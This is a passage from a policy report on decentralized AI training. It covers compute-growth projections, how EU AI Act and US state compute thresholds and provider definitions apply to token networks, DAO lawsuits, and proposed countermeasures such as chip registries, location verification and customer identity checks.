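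Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further, saying the question is "no longer whether the gap will close, but when". It supports this with Epoch AI's growth rates but leaves out the conclusion that catching up this decade is unlikely. It also says that Pluralis-8B trained on "thousands" of graphics chips, while Pluralis counted 330 outside nodes in total and about 60 at a time. It mainly proposes paying contributors through cryptocurrency, so that open models no longer depend on rich companies willing to lose money. But most of what Chutes already pays its miners comes from new tokens rather than customers, so the network still depends on the people who buy and hold those tokens to absorb the losses.

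Many of those who argue that decentralized training can become large would profit if others believed it. Pluralis and Gensyn build decentralized training networks. The cryptocurrency publication BTC-ECHO presents Epoch AI's figures as a long-term argument for investors in TAO, although it also reports the thousandfold gap. The argument may still be right, and Pluralis has published unusually detailed results, but the forecasts deserve more caution than the measurements.

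Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has the opposite interest, since his company trains frontier models in large data centers. In *Import AI 439* (2026), he accepts that decentralized runs will probably never match the frontier. He still calls decentralized training a "political technology" because only about five companies can now afford to compete at the frontier, and pooling chips would let universities, governments and other groups take part. He thinks the number of companies may reach ten in the coming years.

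### When the compute needed for a given ability falls

Catching the frontier is hard because the frontier keeps moving. A fixed level of ability is an easier target, and it becomes easier each year as developers find ways to get the same result with less computation. If the compute that a given ability requires falls by a factor e each year and decentralized runs grow by a factor g, the time to reach it is

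t = ln(F / D) / ln(g × e)

F is now the compute originally needed to reach the ability, so it is fixed. The table starts from a 1,000-fold gap in training compute, roughly the gap between Covenant-72B and Grok 4. For illustration, it assumes that the compute needed to reach the ability falls to a third each year.

| Growth of decentralized runs per year | Years with no savings | Years with a threefold saving each year |
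|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 6.3 |
| 5 times | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 1.7 |

At fivefold growth, decentralized runs would never catch the frontier, but they would reach Grok 4's level in under three years. Epoch AI also expects better methods and hardware to keep decentralized models from trailing very far behind.

It is hard to measure how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of answering a hard science question at a fixed accuracy falls 13-fold each year. That is the price of using a model, which also depends on chip prices and competition, so it overstates the efficiency gains in training. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports that Marin's newer training recipe is 6.7 times as efficient as its older one in theory and 3.6 times as efficient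 in practice. Marin publishes its methods, so decentralized projects can copy them.

They may not get the full benefit, because much of Marin's gain comes from a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces computation but not the number of parameters that nodes have to store and synchronize. In ordinary training, a full copy of the 535-billion-parameter model would take about 8.6 terabytes of memory, which exceeds the combined memory of 100 H100s. Even with Covenant-72B's strong compression, each update would be about 15 gigabytes and take over half an hour to upload from a typical home. Developers could instead split the model across many nodes, but the nodes would then have to exchange data during every training step.

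Covenant-72B's results are a reason not to assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability will fall quickly. The model came out more than two and a half years after Llama 2 70B and roughly matched it with 57% of the compute. If the compute needed had fallen threefold each year, it would have taken only about 5%. A model's score also depends on the quality of its data and on later training in reasoning, which decentralized projects have often done less well than large companies. However, more compute doesn't guarantee a better model, even at the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models. A thousandfold gap in FLOP may therefore overstate the difference in ability.

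Better methods help the largest companies too, so they don't by themselves narrow the gap to the frontier. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks better methods account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Whether the remaining gap protects anyone depends on the danger. A company with a much stronger model might defend against some misuse of weaker ones, for instance by finding software flaws first, but its lead helps less against a weapon that a weaker model can already help build.

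Legal thresholds are also fixed, and decentralized runs are much closer to them than to the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used in decentralized runs grows 20-fold a year, they would reach that threshold in about March 2027. At the slower growth rate since INTELLECT-1, they would reach it in early 2028. At $2.35 per H100-hour, the computation would cost about $16 million before any efficiency losses from decentralization, roughly a ninth of what Bittensor pays all its miners in a year. Epoch AI warns that if enforcement relies on finding large data centers, decentralized projects will limit the size of models that rules can cover.

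Falling compute needs would weaken a fixed threshold even if decentralized training stopped growing. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2029. A developer could then train a model with that ability without crossing the threshold, whether on borrowed machines or in a single data center.

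## What the laws in force say about runs and networks without one owner

Decentralized runs could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 or early 2028 if recent growth continues. The threshold will only matter in practice if it covers the combined compute of all the machines and if someone a regulator can find has to comply. Laws in the EU and three American states handle the counting fairly well but are much less clear about who is responsible. No regulator is known to have applied them to a model without an owner.

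### Counting compute across many machines

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, had two reporting triggers. One applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. The other applied to clusters in a single data center. According to Ansari, a cluster had to exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and have a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. A company with three linked sites of 60,000 H100s each would not have had to report a cluster, but it would still have had to report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

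Proposals from the same period to make data centers check their customers' identities had a similar weakness. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses one in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The requirement would have applied only to customers using enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold. A developer could have stayed below that level at each data center by splitting a run among three or four.

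The laws that followed count the compute used for a model, regardless of the site. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total for the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Developers can use the familiar 6 × N × D or work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed, and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. For example, if 60 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, and then 90 of these chips run at the same rate for another 30 days, the two periods use 6.2 × 10²² and 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.6 × 10²³ in total. The method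 also works when the chips belong to many people, as long as someone keeps the records.

The guidelines also cover models that developers create by merging or averaging weights, which closely matches how DiLoCo works. The compute used to train all the merged weights counts toward the total. Dividing a run among twenty owners therefore wouldn't bring it below the legal threshold, though it may hide the run from a regulator.

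It is less clear whether updates that a network rejects count toward the training compute. If the published number of tokens for Covenant-72B covers only merged updates, adding the work of the seven or eight participants not chosen in a typical round would raise the total from 4.8 × 10²³ to nearly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training examples that a developer later discards, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. It doesn't count failed experiments or tests of a finished model. Rejected updates resemble the discarded examples, but they could also count as failed experiments.

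That difference is larger than the 30% error the guidelines allow in an estimate. Even an honest count of the merged work can be off by more than that. The estimate for Templar-1B, for example, was uncertain by 33% in either direction.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count further because the European Commission uses two measures of training compute. When it assesses systemic risk, it includes the compute used to generate non-public training examples. For its lower thresholds, it counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster that changed the weights, so the broader measure could be about 5.5 times the narrower one for the reinforcement learning stage.

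The broader measure also leaves out some compute. Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible artificial data, so a project might lower its total by publishing the answers its contributors generate. Developers also don't have to count the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs they train on, so a decentralized project could benefit from a company's very large training run without adding that run's FLOP to its total.

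### Who is a provider in the EU

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. As the European Commission quotes the definition, a provider is a person, public authority, agency "or other body" that both develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public repository can count as this.

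Providers outside the EU have the same duties and must normally appoint an authorized representative there before releasing a model. A decentralized project's duties therefore don't depend on whether any of its chips are in Europe.

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Its provider must then:

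- document how the model works and how it was trained, for the EU's AI Office
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training begins. The Commission expects providers to know this early because they have to allocate the computing power in advance. The organizer of a token network doesn't know in advance who will join, but can still calculate the total computation after fixing the model's size and the amount of training text. Nobody can calculate it in advance for a contest like the one on Bittensor's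 subnet 3, where each miner decides how much to train.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so a decentralized model might be able to help with a weapon and still be too far behind them to meet that standard.

The guidelines briefly cover models with many developers. If a collaborative or consortium has different people or organizations develop a model and places it on the market, the group's coordinator is usually the provider, though the group itself might be, depending on the case. This is the closest the guidelines come to addressing a token network, and it assumes that somebody coordinates the group and that the group releases the model.

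Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A group with no turnover could therefore still face a fine of up to €15 million, but the Commission would need to find someone to pay it. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

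### Models that pass from one developer to the next

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

This test suits a company that adapts a finished model, but it works poorly for a long chain of contributors. Suppose ten people improve a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute. The final version has taken four times the original compute, yet none of them has reached the one-third threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that they were acting together.

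The contest on subnet 3 produced such a chain. Without training records from earlier winners, a later miner might have had no way to know or estimate the compute used to train the version they started from. The guidelines then replace the one-third test with a fixed amount, which for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ FLOP. To exceed that with the 8.6-billion-parameter model, a miner would have to train on about 650 billion tokens. That is more text than Pluralis used for its entire 8-billion-parameter run, so probably none of the winners would count as a provider under this test.

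### What an open release changes

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need an authorized representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so a decentralized project that crossed 10²⁵ FLOP would have to meet all the duties even if it released the weights freely.

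To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a license that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the model's design and instructions for using it. Dendrite Holdings, which published the model from subnet 3, left out the tokenizer. The European Commission expects the published information to include the tools needed to build the model into other software, so the company might lose the exemption if the model counted as general-purpose.

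The provider also mustn't make money from access to the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes charging commercial users or offering the model only on a paid website, but optional paid services alongside a free model are acceptable. The guidelines don't discuss tokens whose price may rise when a network releases a good model. Since nobody has to buy such a token to download the weights, the exemption would probably still apply. It would be harder to defend if users had to hold the token to get the model.

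For people who want to run a network anonymously, the exemption helps most by removing the need for an authorized representative. The AI Office then has no contact person in the EU, even though the provider still has duties there.

### Three American laws with nearly the same test

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the law is already in force. New York then amended its RAISE Act to resemble the California law more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

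All three states regulate "frontier developers". The threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations in both California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That is ten times the EU's level for systemic risk. The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the total. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same threshold when it passed the state senate. None of these definitions requires the chips to be in one building or to have one owner.

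Location matters in New York, where it broadens the law's reach. The New York State Senate applied the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. A single contributor in Buffalo might therefore be enough to bring a worldwide run of more than 10²⁶ operations under New York law.

The three states place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In New York, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and register with the state. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large developers.

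The revenue test would probably keep most token networks out of the higher category. A court seems unlikely to treat all the new TAO that Bittensor issues in a year as one developer's revenue. Even if it did, the total would exceed $500 million only at a price above about $380 per TAO.

This matters most in New York, where the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A decentralized group with little revenue could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and have to file reports with the state, but it would not face these penalties if it failed to file them.

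Registration in New York would be awkward even for a rich network without an owner. A large developer there has to name its main place of business, three contact people and, if privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The network couldn't complete the form unless its participants chose a company to represent it.

### Who trains or initiates a model

American lawmakers defined a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. Unlike the EU's provider, a frontier developer doesn't have to release the model. A subnet owner who starts a run and leaves the computing to others might therefore qualify, even if someone else publishes the weights.

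California and New York also require that the person have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, which could exclude individual contributors. If twenty participants split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally, each has used only 6 × 10²⁴. The definition enacted in Illinois is looser. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves more room to argue that a contributor to such a run is covered.

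New York also allows several people to count as one "person", which the New York State Senate defined to include an association or any "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois bill had the same definition when it passed the state senate. Under this definition, the twenty participants could count as a single developer that has used the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A prosecutor would have to show that they were acting in concert, even though they joined to earn tokens and may never have communicated. Their machines merged updates every round, but whether that is enough is an open question.

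California's list of definitions doesn't include "person". A court there would have to decide from general state law whether an informal group is one.

These questions aren't urgent, because decentralized runs are far below 10²⁶ operations. Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much compute to reach that threshold. If the compute used in decentralized runs grows 20-fold a year, it will pass the threshold around the beginning of 2028, or in the second half of 2029 at the slower rate since INTELLECT-1. The threshold may change before then. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

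### Covenant-72B with a company behind it

Covenant-72B is a good test of these rules because it is large for a decentralized model and because a named company, Covenant AI, organized its training.

| Rule | Threshold | Covenant-72B's compute as a share of it | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU test for a general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 480% | Probably |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.8% | No, unless the Commission designates the model |
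| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | 0.48% | No |
| Executive Order 14110, rule for models | 10²⁶ operations | 0.48% | No, even if it were still in force |

Covenant AI is very likely the provider under EU law, because it had the model developed and published it under its own name. The miners resemble contractors, and the European Commission treats the party that commissions and releases a model as the provider, not the contractor who builds it. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor a month later doesn't change this.

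The company's duties are light, though. Covenant AI released the weights under the Apache license, so it can probably use the open-source exemption. It would then need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It wouldn't have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because that duty applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, so the company gets no such delay.

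Two of the smaller decentralized models, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, fall below the 10²³ FLOP threshold, so the provider duties probably don't apply to them. Consilience exceeds the threshold, at 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. But the Commission makes an exception for models that can't competently do a wide range of tasks, and an MMLU score no better than guessing would be a strong argument for applying that exception.

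### The same model without the company

Now suppose an anonymous account had started the run on a subnet, the same participants had trained the model, and another anonymous account had uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. The model and its FLOP count would be the same, but five parties could conceivably be the provider.

Hugging Face almost certainly would not be the provider. In one example in its guidelines, the European Commission says that a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. The host may have duties under other EU laws, which the guidelines don't address. A duty to remove a copy at a regulator's request would be very different from a duty to document how the model was trained, which a host would have no way of knowing.

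The people who wrote the training software are also unlikely to count as the model's developers. Others can use the software to train many models, and its writers may not have known about this one. Nothing in the definition suggests that publishing a training method amounts to developing every model trained with it. The case for treating them as developers would be stronger if they also ran the network, chose the training text or released the weights.

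The validators and contributors were more involved and arguably helped "develop" the model, but they didn't place it on the market. A contributor who had uploaded the weights under their own name would have met the second condition and at least part of the first. The guidelines don't specify how large a share of the development is enough.

The subnet owner comes closest to the coordinator in the Commission's example, but a regulator would have to look at what the owner actually did. When subnet 3 restarted, Steeves coordinated the work even though Dare still held the owner key.

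Even a subnet owner who coordinated everything might fall outside the definition if someone unrelated released the weights, because a provider must both develop the model, or have it developed, and release it. A company normally does both. The Commission could argue that the owner and the releaser were acting for the same group, and that the group is an "other body". No court has settled whether an informal network can be an "other body", or who would pay its fine.

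A volunteer project might also avoid the definition because supplying a model counts only "in the course of a commercial activity". People who train a model together for fun and give it away may not be engaged in one. Token payments strengthen the case that the project is commercial, although they are for the training and not for the model.

The EU rules may still reach a company that uses such a model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. By adding a notice that excludes EU use, an anonymous group could therefore shift its duties to the first European business that adopts its model. Regulators could identify that business, but it would have trouble describing training data it had never seen. The rule does not cover people who download the weights and run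 them privately.

### Lawsuits against organizations without owners

American courts have dealt with software projects that claimed to have nobody in charge. Many of these projects are decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose token holders vote on decisions. The best-known cases did not involve AI and would not bind a European court, but they show how judges look for someone to hold responsible.

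The first is the case against Ooki DAO. Its founders had run a trading service through a company and then handed control to token holders, partly in the hope of avoiding regulation. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO itself for operating without registration. A federal court in California accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that the law recognizes even though it never registered as a company. The court also let the agency deliver its lawsuit through the service's online help chat and discussion forum. In 2023 the court fined the DAO and ordered its website taken offline.

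The ruling suggests that a developer can't escape its duties just by giving a project to its token holders, which is particularly relevant to the American AI laws because New York's definition of a person includes associations. But the judge ruled by default because nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and a network with good lawyers would challenge the reasoning much more strongly.

In Samuels v. Lido DAO, a man who had lost money on a token sued the DAO that issued it and several of its investors. Another federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that, if his allegations were true, the DAO could be a general partnership. The judge let the claims against three investment firms proceed because the man alleged that they had helped run the DAO, but dismissed those against a fourth because the complaint said too little about its role. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and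 didn't establish that anyone was liable.

Large token holders could face serious consequences, because each member of a general partnership can be liable for all of its debts. A court might distinguish between an investor who only owns a subnet's tokens and a validator who helps decide which updates enter the model. That would put more risk on the people with real influence, but it could also discourage careful participants from taking on any role in oversight.

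In Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury, by contrast, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury couldn't sanction some of the programs that ran Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The Treasury had sanctioned the service and listed its blockchain programs, including some that nobody could change or switch off. The court held that these unchangeable programs weren't "property" under the sanctions law, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them.

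Bittensor doesn't fit that description, because a few people can still halt its blockchain. Published weights come closer. But the court decided only what "property" means in one sanctions law. It didn't rule that people who create or release unstoppable software have no legal duties, and an AI regulator would pursue those people rather than the weights.

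## Measures that could still reach decentralized training and inference

Even when a regulator can't identify a provider, a decentralized training run still needs chips, people to install them and somewhere to publish the finished weights, and governments could act on any of these. However, many proposed measures target a company or state that trains in secret, while token networks recruit their contributors in public.

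### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined, well-funded developer could train models above today's legal thresholds at sites too small for any proposed reporting rule. The table gives Rahman's May 2026 ratings of measures that might prevent this, starting with the least burdensome. Rahman recommends all of them except traffic monitoring and bandwidth limits.

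| Measure | Burden on everyone else | Effect against private groups | Effect against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Very low | High | Low |
| Chip registry with location checks | Low | High | Medium |
| Registration of clusters by memory | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Medium | Very low | Very low |
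| Limits on internet bandwidth | Extreme | High | Low |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and nobody has tried the measures against a real hidden training run. None of the measures rates "high" against a state, because a state controls its own territory and can punish informants. Bandwidth limits would work only if a government slowed household connections far below today's speeds. Traffic monitoring rates poorly because most traffic is encrypted and low-communication training sends little data.

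The ranking also assumes a developer who wants to stay hidden. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B in the open, with the participants' accounts on a public blockchain, and an official with the right hardware could have joined the run. In such a case, the regulator knows about the training but lacks the participants' names and a way to stop them. A chip registry might supply some of the names, but informants and surprise inspections would add much less than they would against a secret project.

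### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to stay relevant, because low-communication training changes how developers can connect chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. They suggest that export rules also take account of memory speed and the networking equipment inside each node, which matter even when the links between nodes are slow.

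The Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% payment to the government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would tighten export rules. As of January 2026, it would require a license for chips above one level of computing power and ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern.

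Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes the version lawmakers were negotiating in December. It would block, for at least 18 months, sales of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation newer than the H200. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Lawmakers may have to decide whether that includes a Chinese company that starts a subnet and pays miners in other countries to train its model.

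Export controls would remove few machines from today's token networks, because nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. They may also encourage the methods that make decentralized training possible. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to get more out of the chips they have.

The cost falls mainly on the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in three months from selling less advanced chips to China. Lawmakers want to attach the new restrictions to the annual defense bill, which the columnist Todd Tiahrt opposes because of the cost to these companies. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urges Congress to pass the bill in a form that doesn't harm the AI chip industry.

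### Registries and location checks

Sales controls don't track where a chip goes afterward. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Rahman thinks a registry would work especially well against distributed training. A distributed run is less efficient than one in a single data center, so it needs more chips, and a developer would struggle to find enough unregistered ones.

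Location verification would help officials check what owners report. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

d ≤ c × t / 2

where d is the distance between the chip and the server, c the speed of light and t the time from challenge to answer. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server, or within about 1,000 if the signal traveled through optical fiber, where light is a third slower. A late answer proves little, because a busy network also causes delays.

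Location verification could show that a chip sold to a German company was still in Europe, but it couldn't identify the building or the work the chip was doing. Rahman writes that location verification on enough chips "would preclude distributed training" because the authorities could track down the nodes. That seems too strong, because the authorities would know roughly where a very large number of lawful chips were but would still have to work out which of them were training a model together.

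The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, would bring some of this into American law. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, although Asianet Newsable describes the requirement as mandatory location verification. The text Rehman quotes also accepts periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for an audit they expect, and that nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason.

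The chip industry disputed whether tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But it has been hard to argue that tracking is impossible since the end of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track where its processors are.

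In November, the Senate's defense bill contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three in the final version. Congress had not yet voted on the final text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

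Even then, the Chip Security Act's mechanisms would apply only to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. An American who buys a chip at home and lends it to a token network would have nothing to report. The Act would therefore miss most of the world's AI compute, and it may also miss many of the gaming cards used to train Pluralis-8B, depending on which chips the final text covers. A registry meant for decentralized training would have to include domestic owners. If it also included gaming cards, it would burden millions of people who have never trained a model, and Rahman's "low" burden rating would no longer be realistic.

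### Limits built into the chip

Some researchers want chips to count their own FLOP or to stop working unless authorized. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across each chip. As the chip computes, each block uses up an allowance granted in advance. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to the 80 billion in an H100, or 0.5%. Another proposal is a license that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a chip missing from the registry would eventually shut down.

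A reliable meter would fill a gap in the legal thresholds by letting regulators add up the FLOP of a run without trusting anyone's records. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and that replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. If work began now, on-chip meters would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Decentralized runs could pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold years earlier, and most of today's chips would never get a meter.

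A related proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Rahman expects this to block the communication that DiLoCo needs between nodes, but this is doubtful because DiLoCo works without high-speed links. The limit would affect large unapproved clusters more than many small nodes.

### Cloud companies and their customers

For billing and fraud detection, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari rates these records as ready for regulators to use today. In one test, software that analyzed such data recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who want to hide their work.

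"Know your customer" rules, modeled on those for banks, would add customers' names to these records by requiring cloud companies to verify who a customer is, who owns the business and what the computing is for. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which companies would also count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

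The alert's threshold would determine whether it caught a decentralized run. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, one H100 would take about 6.9 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so an alert set at a tenth of that would trigger at about 690,000 H100-hours. Training Covenant-72B took the equivalent of about 330,000 H100-hours in total, and if 20 participants had shared the work equally, each would have used fewer than 17,000. An alert low enough to catch one of them would also flag many ordinary businesses.

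Transformer suggests that cloud companies share information through a government program, so that officials could see a customer's total usage even when it is split among several providers. This could work well for one customer with several accounts. In a token network, the accounts belong to different people, and officials would also have to know that those people were taking part in the same training run. For Covenant-72B, officials could have started from the public list of participants. Sharing would also give the government a detailed picture of what private companies are developing, and many companies would resist that.

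The United States has no general duty of this kind. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the order is no longer in force. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks was too slow to keep up with the risk of divided runs. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took what Eastland calls a first step toward blocking Chinese firms' access to clusters that could train advanced models. A cloud company can hardly obey such a rule without knowing who its customers are, so customer checks may return in this narrower form.

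Customer identity checks would cover contributors who rent machines from a cloud company. They would miss people who own their chips, and they would be awkward to apply to rental marketplaces such as Akash, where many small owners offer machines. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the marketplace or each owner must check the customer. Putting the duty on the marketplace seems more practical, since an individual with one server has no good way to verify a stranger's passport.

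### Informants and inspectors

A secret run at hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it, so Rahman rates whistleblower programs highly as a measure against private groups. These programs also work with existing hardware. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties.

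The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for chip smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, and that employers could not punish them for reporting. Officials would have to open a formal investigation into a credible report within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but by December there was no sign that the House had voted on it, so it was still far from becoming law, unlike the three bills in the defense package.

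The bill covers export violations, not training. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training runs, but a reward paid out of fines works only if someone has violated a rule that carries a fine. If informants could claim up to 30% of New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation, they would get at most $300,000. Someone who reported a token network with little revenue would get nothing, because the fine applies only to large developers.

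Inspections can follow up on a report. Rahman points to U.S. and Russian visits to each other's nuclear facilities, and argues that inspecting even one node could yield evidence about the rest of a training run. Because newer methods allow training to continue after some nodes are lost, Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. This is reasonable when the sites are small data centers. Inspections become much more intrusive if the nodes are gaming computers in people's homes, and most of the owners may not have broken any law.

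### Weight hosts, interfaces and payments

None of the measures in Rahman's ranking would do much about a model that is already public. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if someone has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. The least invasive would apply to the companies through which most people get or use a model.

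A government could require sites that host model weights to remove a model it judged dangerous. One such site, Hugging Face, already has content guidelines and relies partly on its users for moderation, according to The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable*. Removal would stop casual downloads and would be most effective in the first hours, before many people had copies. It would also take the model away from researchers who want to study its risks.

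Interfaces are easier to control, as OpenRouter showed when it cut off most of Phala's traffic. A law could require such services to identify heavy users or block certain models. Chutes customers already use accounts, so adding an identity check would be technically simple. But the check would end anonymous use for people with good reasons for privacy, and it would not affect networks like Petals, which people can join directly.

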